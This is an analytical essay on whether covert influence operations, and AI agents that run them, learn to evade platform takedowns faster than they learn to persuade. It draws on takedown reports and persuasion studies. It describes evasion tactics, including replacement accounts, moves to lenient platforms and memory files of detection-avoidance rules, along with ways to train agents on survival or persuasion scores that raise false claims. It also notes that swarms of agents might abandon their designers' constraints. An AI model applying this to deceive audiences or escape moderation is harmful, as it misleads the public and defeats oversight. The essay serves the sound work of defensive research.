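In June 2020 Twitter announced that it had removed 7,340 accounts linked to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. *Information Operations in Turkey* looked for remaining accounts, starting with 13 live ones that closely resembled those removed. It collected the followers and friends of these 13 and kept the 7,973 accounts created since the start of 2020. It suggests that 169 of these directly replaced accounts Twitter had removed.

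The 169 likely replacements, one for every 43 accounts removed, are better evidence of how far the operation had rebuilt than the 7,973 accounts. Some of the 7,973 were probably real supporters of the party, and all were new only because the researchers had left out older accounts, so that figure doesn't show that the operation had returned to full size within months.

Of the removed accounts that were active in 2020, all but four posted for the last time in January, five months before Twitter announced the takedown. That month, these accounts interacted with the newer ones 530 times, mostly by retweeting them, which made the newer accounts more visible. Twitter may have suspended many of the old accounts in January, or the operators may have expected a takedown and started moving to new accounts. They had reason to, since Twitter had suspended more than 3,000 of the network's accounts in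 2018 and 2019.

An operator with replacement accounts ready loses less with each suspension but is no harder to detect, so replacing accounts is different from evasion. The study also found that the network's main topics had changed, although it did not test whether the new topics were more convincing.

Riddell, Graf and Foster, in *Exposure, Enforcement, and Then What?*, describe three more operations that carried on after investigators exposed them:

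- "Enemies of the People" published personal information about American election officials in December 2020, and the FBI attributed it to Iran. It lost its websites and accounts but returned in January with new ones and a statement that its authors were "American patriots". The old accounts had openly carried the campaign's name, while the new ones posed as unconnected individuals.
- News Front is a pro-Russian outlet based in Crimea. In May 2020 Facebook removed 140 accounts, pages and groups that it linked to News Front and a similar site. News Front carried on under other names, with identical copies of its articles.
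- The "Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens" was a fake right-leaning news outlet, which the FBI linked to people from the Internet Research Agency. Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn removed its accounts, but Gab and Parler, two smaller networks popular with the American right, did not. Gab's chief executive said it was "irrelevant to us who runs it or why". The operators published more than 30 articles in the two weeks after their exposure, and Riddell and colleagues saw no attempt to return to the platforms that had removed them.

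None of these operators is known to have tried to make their message more convincing, and News Front did not even change the text. However, Riddell and colleagues chose operations that had persisted, and they note that other operators close down immediately. They give no audience figures. They ask how far quotas determine whether operators adapt, and the leaked targets from the Social Design Agency suggest that quotas could matter a great deal, because an employee who has to produce 400 comments needs somewhere to post them more than a better argument.

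The fake newsroom illustrates what Goldstein calls arbitrage, a finance term for profiting from differences between markets. If one platform cracks down, operators have a reason to build up accounts on a more lenient one, or at least to take fewer precautions there. The resulting drop in suspensions could look like growing skill at evasion, even if the operators had only moved to where nobody was looking for them. But Gab and Parler offered a smaller audience that already agreed with much of what the newsroom published. The operators might still have mobilised those readers, but there were fewer people to persuade.

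### What operators give up to stay hidden

Operators who hide carefully find it harder to build an audience, because the behaviour that attracts one can also get them noticed by the platform. In October 2019 Facebook suspended 50 Instagram accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency. Reuters' *Russian Operatives Sacrifice Followers to Stay Under Cover on Facebook* (2019) quotes Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, as saying that going viral very fast is exactly what the company's automated systems detect.

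The 50 accounts had about 246,000 followers between them, or roughly 5,000 each. Some of the agency's earlier accounts had hundreds of thousands. The operators' caution did not stop Facebook from catching them, and Graphika, a social media analysis company, thought it had left the accounts with less personality, which may have put off potential followers.

This comparison is rough because it sets an average against the agency's most successful accounts. Facebook may also have caught the later accounts before they had time to grow. And Gleicher had an interest in saying that Facebook's defences were working.

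That June, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had exposed a more extreme case, Secondary Infektion, which created a new account for almost every post, including its claims about an invented plot to assassinate Boris Johnson. Nimmo, then at Graphika, told Reuters that this made the accounts harder to connect but also meant that each post reached few people. An account with one post has no followers, and suspending it hardly matters to an operator who has already finished with it. The operation's greatest success came about a month after Nimmo's comments, through Jeremy Corbyn, who had the audience its own accounts lacked.

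Newer data from X show a similar pattern. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracks pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts that post automatically or misrepresent who runs them. Between 2024 and 2026, these accounts halved their number of posts, began to behave less like bots, and put more work into what they posted. Among pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages used is now six, up from two. Yet in all three years, the typical account received only one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts.

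The company thinks the operators want to avoid X's bot detection and to stand out among mass-produced AI content. It did not measure how long accounts survived, so the figures do not show whether the operators avoided detection. It also studied only accounts that persisted, so any that X suspended quickly would be missing.

Each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts did much better than the rest. They had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, at least 50 times the typical rate. Some of those reactions came from other fake accounts, but many were real. An operator who looked only at the share of accounts that survived would count these accounts the same as any others, even though the operation would lose most of its genuine audience without them.

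The operators in these cases clearly changed how they hid, but there is little sign that they got better at it. Meta was still blocking Doppelganger's ads, and several of the operations survived by replacing accounts or moving elsewhere. Operators who became good at evasion might not appear in any of these studies. Nobody measured persuasion directly, and indirect indicators such as clicks and reactions either fell or stayed low.

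### Adding up the total effect

Hiding can be worthwhile even if it costs an operation some of its audience. A simple formula shows when:

total effect = accounts × days online × genuine views per day × effect per view

- Accounts is the number of accounts the operation uses.
- Days online is how long each one lasts.
- Genuine views per day is how often real people outside the operation see an account's posts on an average day.
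- Effect per view is the average number of minds changed each time someone sees a post.

Suppose an operation has 1,000 accounts that each last 10 days and get 50 genuine views a day. That comes to 500,000 views. If one view in 10,000 changes someone's mind, the operation changes 50 minds. These numbers are invented, and the persuasion rate may be far too high, but they make it possible to compare different kinds of improvement.

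| Change | Accounts | Days online | Views per day | Minds changed per 10,000 views | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Accounts last four times as long | 1,000 | 40 | 50 | 1 | 200 |
| Accounts last four times as long, but hiding halves their views | 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 1 | 100 |
| Messages are 20% more persuasive | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 1.2 | 60 |
| Four times as many accounts | 4,000 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 200 |

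Better evasion can therefore increase an operation's influence even if its messages are no more persuasive. In this example, making the messages 20 percent more persuasive has the same effect as keeping the accounts online for two more days. If hiding quadruples the accounts' lifetime, it increases the operation's influence as long as it cuts their daily views by less than three-quarters. An operation that uses each account for a single post is likely to have little influence. If each of 1,000 posts got five views, the expected number of minds changed would be only 0.5.

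The operator can count its accounts and the days they last, and can estimate genuine views by subtracting its own activity. It could therefore look for the best balance between hiding and reach without observing persuasion, as the planners of "Data Center Bandwagon" apparently hoped to do, or copy the accounts that survive. But this works only if the persuasive effect per view stays the same. If cautious posts are also dull, hiding will lower that effect as well as reach, and the operator won't see the drop. Longer account lifetimes also add no persuasion if the effect per view is zero.

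The last row of the table shows that buying 3,000 more accounts has the same effect as making the original 1,000 last four times as long. At the market prices in the NATO experiment, the extra accounts would cost between about €30 and €2,100, not counting the work of running them. An operator with access to cheap accounts may therefore have little reason to learn evasion.

However, a new account is unlikely to get 50 genuine views a day, because it has no followers. Suppose each account gets 10 views on its first day, 20 on its second, and so on. An account that lasts 10 days gets 550 views, and one that lasts 40 days gets 8,200, about 15 times as many, so keeping an account running matters much more than having a supply of replacements. Growth like this can't continue forever, and an account that keeps showing posts to the same followers will eventually run out of people to persuade. But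 this early growth helps explain why operators of established personas worry more about suspensions than operators of throwaway accounts do.

The factors also affect one another. If Gleicher is right that loud accounts get caught sooner, an operator who doubles an account's daily views may halve its lifetime and end up with the same total views.

### Planted articles and a front organisation

An operation can also reach people without relying on its own accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two that mostly used other people's audiences. OpenAI calls them "Bogus Bylines" and "Dark Clark".

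Bogus Bylines was an operation from Iran that appeared to be run by a business for a client. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran war, then offered them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators also generated batches of social media comments. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four of the Breakout Scale but the comments only in Category Two, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports.

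The comparison is useful because the same operators used both methods at around the same time. But the scale partly determines the result, since it puts content that mainstream media repeat uncritically in Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), yet the articles often drew few comments or reactions (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

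Published articles can also outlast the accounts of their supposed authors. One of the invented journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had X and Instagram accounts that appeared to be suspended by the time of OpenAI's report. But posts under that name were still up on Daily Kos, a progressive American news site, when NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) was published. They were in the site's community section, where anyone can publish without review.

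Dark Clark was a Russian operation in Latin America that tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence local politics. Its operators seem to have used an invented person called "Mia Clark" to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research. The Burke Institute, the fake think tank that OpenAI had exposed in August, used copied research instead.

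OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the highest rating it has given to any operation it has disrupted. A scheme in Peru was a major reason for the rating. By their own account, the operators posed as education officials in Lima in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event had taken place, and the story then reached the Polish press. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting that Poland deny entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

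The scheme is also an exception to premise 2, that operators do not see quickly or clearly whether they have persuaded anyone. According to the operators' reports, some schools sent back photographs of their events. A school in Lima would be unlikely to hold an event about Bandera unprompted, so the operators could see that a particular email had changed what people did. Similarly, the Iranian operators knew which editors had accepted which articles. As with harassment, results are easier to see when an operator has a few identifiable targets.

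An operator, human or AI, could use these replies to become better at deceiving schools and editors. But the effect on the wider public would still be hard to see. For example, nobody knows whether the news from Peru changed any Polish reader's opinion of Ukraine, and the far-right politician may have held the same view for years.

There is no evidence that either group chose these methods because it had lost accounts elsewhere. The methods are old, and OpenAI says both operations closely resembled complex ones from before the spread of AI. In 2020, the fake newsroom on Gab and Parler also recruited Americans who did not know whom they were writing for. But Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines show that an operation can gain reach without getting better at keeping fake accounts online.

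Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and has found that those that got their content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Some of the difference may be due to money or skill, because an operation that can pay local researchers probably has other advantages too. Getting content into real outlets is also slow. The Iranian operators placed about seven articles a month, a small fraction of what the Social Design Agency's quotas required.

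### Denials and fact-checks as feedback

Dark Clark's operators could also watch for public denials. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. Johnson reports that the Bolivian government officially denied it. In Ecuador, the operation spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In March, a fact-checking organisation debunked a video claiming that Ecuador's government was secretly recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine.

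A denial has several advantages over a view count as feedback. It costs the operator nothing and usually concerns one specific claim. Fake accounts can inflate views but can't easily produce a government statement. A denial is also a sign that the claim has spread beyond the operation's own accounts, because officials and fact-checkers rarely respond to rumours that nobody has heard.

A denial does not show that anyone believed the claim, though, and it may convince those who did that it was false. It may also spread the claim to people who had never heard it. An operator who counted every denial as a success could become good at inventing alarming stories that officials have to answer, whether or not those stories moved opinion as intended.

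Denials are also rare, and the operator may not be the only source of a rumour. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Lautman reports that these included activities previously linked to Politology, a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence network, such as a made-up story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. An AI agent that learned from such claims would try to repeat someone else's successes.

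Officials often can't avoid giving operators this kind of feedback. If residents of La Paz think their taps are about to run dry, the government has to tell them otherwise, even if the people who made the recording are watching for its reply.

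## AI agents that learn from suspensions and engagement

The operators described so far were mostly people, who revised their methods about as often as they held meetings or wrote reports. AI agents can repeat the same loop of acting, observing and revising much faster. A program can run a thousand accounts, check each one every hour and change its plans within minutes. Agents can also record what they learn in a shared file that the others read before acting, so a lesson from one account reaches the rest at once and isn't lost when an employee leaves.

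Checking accounts more often does not make the platform act sooner, though. Twitter's purges of the bots that manipulated Turkish trending topics came seven to nine months apart, so an agent would have learned very little from hourly checks between them.

A shared file also spreads mistakes. Suppose an agent compares 20 pairs of equally effective practices every week. At the usual 5 percent significance level, it will wrongly find a difference about once a week. After a year, its file will contain about 50 rules that do nothing, and every account in the operation will follow them.

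### Three kinds of improvement

Suppose a platform suspends 60 of an operation's 200 accounts on a Tuesday. The agent running them might guess at the cause and post differently on Wednesday. This changes only the agent's plan, not the underlying model. The agent can make such a change after a single day of suspensions, but the new plan is only as good as the guess, and the agent may lose what it learned when it starts a new session unless it has saved a record.

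A human operator might instead rewrite the agent's standing instructions. This is slower, but the operator can use information the agent never saw, such as a news story about the takedown. The operator can also give the same instructions to a different model.

Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it behaves differently even without new instructions. It usually takes many scored examples. The operator also needs a model it can train, such as an open model, which anyone can download and modify.

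The clearest field evidence is of operators adding to their agents' instructions. Anthropic found that the operation that cloned an Iranian activist's account used a shared platform of AI agents with long-term memory files. It linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. Over time the operators added lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing every session.

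These files show that operators store evasion rules where an AI agent will use them, but not that the agent discovered the rules. People updated the files, a committee approved content, and Anthropic does not link any of the rules to a suspension. The operators also used the same playbook in every workspace, whereas someone testing which rules worked would have varied them.

A file can also keep an operation from changing. Anthropic linked another operation, with about 300 fake influencer accounts, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator used a "master doctrine file" to give an AI persona called "Deadshot" the same mission in hundreds of sessions, which kept the work consistent whether or not the doctrine was effective.

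Automation also does not always speed up revision. The operator in Bangladesh who mass-produced false news had a largely automatic system, but it queued videos for YouTube months in advance. What happened to published videos could not affect those already in the queue unless somebody changed it.

Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents reworked its tools when security products flagged them. This was a cyber operation, though, and whether a product flags a tool is a much clearer test than any influence operation has.

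### Training on outcomes that a program can check

AI developers have had great success training models on tasks where a program can check the result. In mathematics, for example, a model attempts the same problem many times and a program compares each answer with the correct one. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, and the model tries again. Developers do the same with code, which they can run against tests.

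This works well for the reasons Wei gives in his essay on verification. Checking an answer takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so a model can receive millions of scores. Every attempt at a problem starts from the same place, so a difference in scores usually reflects a difference in the attempts. Correct answers also stay correct over time.

A program can just as easily check whether an account is still online. A government could also afford the accounts. At the prices in the NATO experiment, 100,000 basic accounts would cost between about €1,000 and €70,000, not counting the work of running them.

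Delay is more of a problem, because this kind of training proceeds in rounds. Suppose a training run takes 500 rounds, each using results from the model's latest version. If the operator waits a week each round to see which accounts survive, the run will take almost ten years. Waiting only a day would shorten it to about 16 months, but an account that the platform suspended on the second day would count as a success. Running more accounts at once gives the operator more results per round but doesn't shorten the wait.

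Whether an account is suspended is a less reliable training signal than whether a mathematics answer is correct. If a platform suspends an account because it is linked to another, training will discourage whatever the account happened to be doing. Using a larger model does not solve this credit assignment problem. Training will also count an account as a success if the platform has detected it but left it online.

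Finally, platforms change their defences, so what a model learned from last year's suspensions may be outdated. An operator can delete an outdated rule from a file in a minute, but removing a habit trained into a model is harder. The more often a platform changes its defences, the more an operator would gain from revising plans and instructions instead of training the model.

Survival is therefore easy to check but a poor training signal. Persuasion would be a better signal but is usually hard to check, though there are exceptions. OpenAI describes "Date Bait", a romance scam probably run from Cambodia, in which an automated chatbot greeted targets before handing them to human operators who also used AI. The scammers knew they had persuaded someone when the money arrived, but an operator trying to lower support for Ukraine gets no comparable confirmation.

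### Training models to please an audience

Engagement is easier to use for training than survival or persuasion, and researchers have tried training on it with simulated readers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one task, the models wrote social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated readers with different personas, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two posts about the same article. El and Zou trained the models on the posts that most readers preferred, using 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

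In a second method, the model also learned to predict readers' comments on the posts. For both methods, the researchers compared the trained model with the original and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for false content.

| Model | Training | Contests won against the original | Posts with false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen | Readers' choices | 55.4% | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% |
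| Llama | None | – | 7.78% |
| Llama | Readers' choices | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% |

Both models became more popular with the simulated readers, but only Qwen's posts became less accurate. The number of Qwen posts with false content rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, which is the paper's headline 188.6 percent increase in disinformation. Llama's posts became more accurate, though they had started with far more false content than Qwen's.

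The results were more consistent when the models wrote campaign statements for election candidates. The share of statements with false content rose from 5.7 to 7.2 percent for Qwen and from 5.1 to 6.4 percent for Llama under the second method, and both models won more simulated votes. The paper's summary reports a 4.9 percent gain in votes alongside a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the first figure came from Llama and the second from Qwen. Training for engagement can make a model less truthful, but how much depends on the model and the task.

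These experiments also qualify the example of a training run with 500 rounds. El and Zou got measurable gains from a single pass through their training data, but their readers had to choose between two posts about the same article. On a real platform, different people see different posts at different times, and most of them don't react to any. Suspended operators also don't usually get comments explaining what went wrong.

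El and Zou checked one result with real people, who compared product descriptions by the trained and original versions of Llama. The people preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, very close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. Simulated readers may therefore help predict which advertisement people will prefer. El and Zou did not run this check for the social media posts or campaign statements, and choosing the better of two texts is very different from changing one's mind about a politician.

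### Agents that review their own results

AI agents can also respond to engagement without any training. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents, all running on the same model. Ten promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom already leaned towards the campaign's views. The researchers ran three versions of the simulation three times each, with 50 rounds per run.

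In the simplest version, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most elaborate version, they reviewed their engagement figures every five rounds and proposed new tactics. A separate agent then combined these into a shared list of five.

Ordinary users re-shared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times in the simplest version, 1.02 times when the agents knew their teammates, and 1.19 times when they also held regular reviews. Comments stayed at about 0.33 per post in all three versions. Knowing their teammates added more re-shares than the reviews did, but each version was run only three times, so the exact split between the two may be due to chance.

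The experiment is weak evidence of learning because the researchers compared the three versions with each other, not the early rounds with the later ones. Agents in every version could see reactions to their earlier posts, and one explained that it was repeating a message because something similar had "already gained some engagement". But the averages don't show whether the agents got better at attracting re-shares over time.

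The simulated platform also never suspended anyone. On a real platform, the tactics that won re-shares might have led to takedowns, because the campaign agents became more alike as they became more successful. A measure of how often they re-shared the same posts rose from 0.28 to 0.35, compared with 0.11 among ordinary users. Schroeder and colleagues point out that platforms generally detect coordinated accounts by looking for suspiciously similar behaviour.

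Neither experiment therefore tests the main claim about AI-run operations, that agents will improve faster at evasion than at persuasion. Testing it would require agents that receive feedback from both suspensions and engagement, and a separate measure of persuasion that is withheld from the agents. IO Factory, the simulation with up to 100,000 agents, includes campaigns that adapt to feedback, but Olejnik and colleagues say that its results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

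### The forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues expect more from such agents than these experiments have shown. They think the Internet Research Agency's work in 2016 shows how cost, speed and the number of attempts limit human-run operations, and that AI could loosen all three limits. Besides the millions of small A/B tests mentioned earlier, they suggest that agents trained by trial and error could infer people's voting intentions from their responses.

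Swarms that improve themselves are a prediction, unlike deepfakes, which appeared in several election campaigns in 2024. The prediction depends on the agents having enough signals to learn from.

That condition can be hard to meet. Suppose 1 percent of the people who see a message click "like", and a better version would raise this to 1.2 percent. By the formula used earlier for suspensions, an operator would need about 42,600 views of each version to detect the difference reliably. An operation with 1,000 accounts that each get 50 genuine views a day would need almost two days for this one test. Looser statistical standards or a much larger audience would shorten the test, but an operation that few people see cannot run millions of useful tests, however fast its agents are.

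Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to get better at evasion. They describe an arms race in which operators adapt to each new form of detection, so defenders can realistically hope to make attacks more expensive but not to stop them all. If they are right, AI-run operations will improve at both evasion and engagement, and the prediction that evasion will improve first depends on whether operations get more feedback from suspensions or from engagement. A swarm with many accounts and few readers would learn mostly from suspensions, while one with a large following would learn mostly from engagement.

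Large groups of agents may also develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their designers gave them. An operation could then become very effective at something its client didn't ask for.

### What agents did in 2026

In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a more ordinary use of AI, in which operators typically combined AI models with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used different models for different steps.

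This division of work makes it harder for a model to learn. A model that only writes posts gets no information about suspended accounts unless someone provides it. OpenAI estimated that the Chinese "cyber special operations" effort involved at least hundreds of staff, so any feedback might have had to pass through several people before reaching a model.

Some operators have since automated more of the work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users, probably based in China, who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. People still directed this work, as they did in the operations that OpenAI exposed in October, which planted articles and set up a fake research centre.

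The strongest evidence of AI-run operations comes from a *New York Times* investigation in September 2026, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). American officials and security researchers told the newspaper that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents for every stage of a campaign, from opening fake accounts to coordinating their messages. The agents ran on open Chinese models, which operators can train further and run on their own computers, where no AI company can cut off their access.

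The people who described these campaigns called them crude, but the accounts in the Iranian one, which posed as ordinary Americans, had nearly 80,000 followers. That is a large audience compared with those of most exposed operations. But DiResta (2026) says in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains uncertain whether campaigns like these influence public opinion, even if AI makes them bigger and better.

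It is also unclear how much the agents controlled. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes what looks like the same Iranian campaign, or part of it. Meta removed 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that had posed as everyday Americans and shared memes against the Republican Party. But Axios reports only that the operators used AI to create some of the content, which is a much smaller role than running every stage.

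In the report announcing this takedown, Meta described automated systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". Adapting content could mean learning from results, or it could just mean translating a post or rewriting it for another platform. No operation made public so far is known to have learned from suspensions without human direction.

One of the Israeli cases, a campaign about Israel's elections, could have provided a test. The American officials traced it to IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, denies that the company runs influence campaigns and says it was researching how people might misuse AI models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to AI agents, but that only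 about 1,000 of them worked.

If platforms had suspended the other 9,000 accounts while the agents were using them, the agents would have had unusually many failures to learn from. But many of the accounts may have been useless when the company bought them, and Sellek's published comments do not explain what went wrong. Sellek said the agents were not very successful when they used the working accounts to comment on posts and increase engagement. The agents also posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, so it would have been hard to count a shift in opinion in either direction as a success.

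## How an AI-run operation could measure persuasion

Platforms give operators little evidence of whether their posts persuade anyone, but operators can look for it elsewhere. They can survey people, measure attitudes before and after a conversation, test messages on simulated readers, or post where people announce that they have changed their minds. The possibility of measuring persuasion in these ways is the most serious objection to the argument about AI-run operations. If these methods work, premise 2 holds only for operators who can't or don't use them, and an AI agent could try to raise a persuasion score just as it could an account survival rate.

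### Testing messages in surveys

Legitimate campaigns already test their messages this way. Hewitt and colleagues studied tests that Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns bought from the company Swayable. Swayable randomly assigned people to watch either a campaign's video or a public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving, then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the two groups' answers measures how much the ad persuaded people, at least in the short term.

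The average ad raised support by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, by 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the ads' true effects were 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively, after *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrected the first figure from 1.5. An ad one standard deviation above the average was roughly 50 percent more persuasive than the average ad.

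An operator can benefit from a test without being certain which message is best. It can try several and use the one that scores highest, which will beat a random choice on average. If the true effects and the survey errors both follow a bell curve, the average gain is:

gain = *k* × *s* × √(*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²))

- *s* is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects.
- *e* is the standard deviation of the error in each survey estimate.
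- *k* depends on how many messages the operator tests, and is about 1.16 for five.

Suppose 460 people see each of five messages, and their answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30. Then *e* is 30 ÷ √460, or about 1.4. If the messages vary as much as the 2018 ads, choosing the top scorer gains about 1.15 points. If they vary as little as the 2020 presidential ads, it gains only 0.07 points. Either test costs $5,750 at the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues use. Testing is therefore well worth the money in some contests but nearly useless in others. Presidential elections, which attract many influence operations, may be among the worst places to try it.

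Hewitt and colleagues also simulated how testing ads would affect a typical Senate campaign. They assumed that untested ads gain one vote for every $200 and that each ad costs $15,000 to produce. Testing gained a campaign with a $1 million budget another 1,581 votes, about a third more than without testing. A $5 million campaign gained another 15,197, about 60 percent more, because it could afford to spend more on testing.

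An operator that writes posts with AI avoids most of the production cost but usually lacks an audience, and better wording makes little difference when a video has only four views.

The simulation also assumes that every ad's advantage in a survey shrinks by the same proportion when the ad runs in the real world. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption. For the 2020 races below the presidency, the errata compare an average effect of 1.51 points in surveys with about 0.015 points in the field, roughly a hundredfold drop. If some messages fade faster than others, or work only on people who are paid to watch to the end, the message that does best in the survey may not be the best one to post.

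An operator's lessons about persuasion may not last, either. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as anger, testimonials or a positive tone predicted which ads persuaded people. Only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a consistent and statistically significant result. "Pushy" ads did more for a candidate's favourability in both sets of 2020 races, though not for voting intentions. The rules an AI agent saved to its memory file during one election might therefore be useless in the next. This weakens the earlier suggestion that knowledge of persuasion outlasts knowledge of what gets accounts suspended. Results seem to last longer within a single campaign, since policy ads that did well in one test tended to do well again six months later.

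Message testing is now an ordinary commercial service. Swayable claims in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the "overwhelming majority" of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. A covert operator would have to mislead such a company about the operation's purpose or find its own respondents in the target country.

### Learning from conversations

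A survey can rank finished messages, but an AI model can also learn from how a conversation goes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

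The researchers then used the results to try to make models more persuasive. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain. They also used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how a reply will change someone's attitude. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This made two open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, went from shifting attitudes by about 6 points to about 9, at least matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

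This is direct evidence that an AI system can get better at persuading real people if someone gives it data on persuasion. It also shows why imitating successful conversations is worse than learning what made them succeed. A conversation may have succeeded because the other person was easy to convince, and a model that imitates it also learns the parts that made no difference. The reward model was trained to predict which replies would change attitudes, so it could learn from failures as well.

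Collecting the data would be expensive for a small operator. At $2.50 each, 56,283 conversations would cost about $141,000, and paying someone for nine minutes probably costs more than paying them for a short survey. But the operator would pay for the training data only once and could use the resulting model on many issues.

The more persuasive systems were usually less accurate. The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Lying does not seem to have made the models persuasive, though. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true. An operator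 might not mind the errors, but fact-checkers would have more false claims to expose.

### Whether the gains carry over to short posts

Most fake accounts post a sentence or two to people who weren't looking for a discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues partly tested persuasion without conversation by having some participants only read a 200-word message written by AI. Conversations were 41 percent more persuasive than messages from GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive than messages from GPT-4.5. The messages still shifted attitudes by about 7 points, so text can persuade without a conversation when people are paid to read it.

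*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. But the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI model to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching.

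The slower model made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. This is probably one reason for the loss, since the number of claims closely tracked persuasion in both humans and AI. A post on X has room for only one or two claims, so a reward model that learned to prefer fact-filled replies in long conversations may not help much there. It could help an operation that talks to people privately, like the one that cloned an Iranian activist's account.

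The coaching is also relevant to premise 3. The 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's attitude. Operators almost never get feedback this good. The debaters responded by making 54 percent more claims, but became only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each had held only about 20 conversations, while the reward model learned from 56,283. An AI-run operation could pool its conversations as human employees can't, so it might benefit from feedback that helped the debaters very little.

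Even a correct score taken right after a conversation can overstate the lasting effect. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. An agent that judged itself by immediate results might choose arguments whose effect soon fades.

Changes in attitude also do not reliably indicate changes in behaviour. The 2026 study cites earlier work in which AI's effects on the two were sometimes unrelated. In the study's own test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

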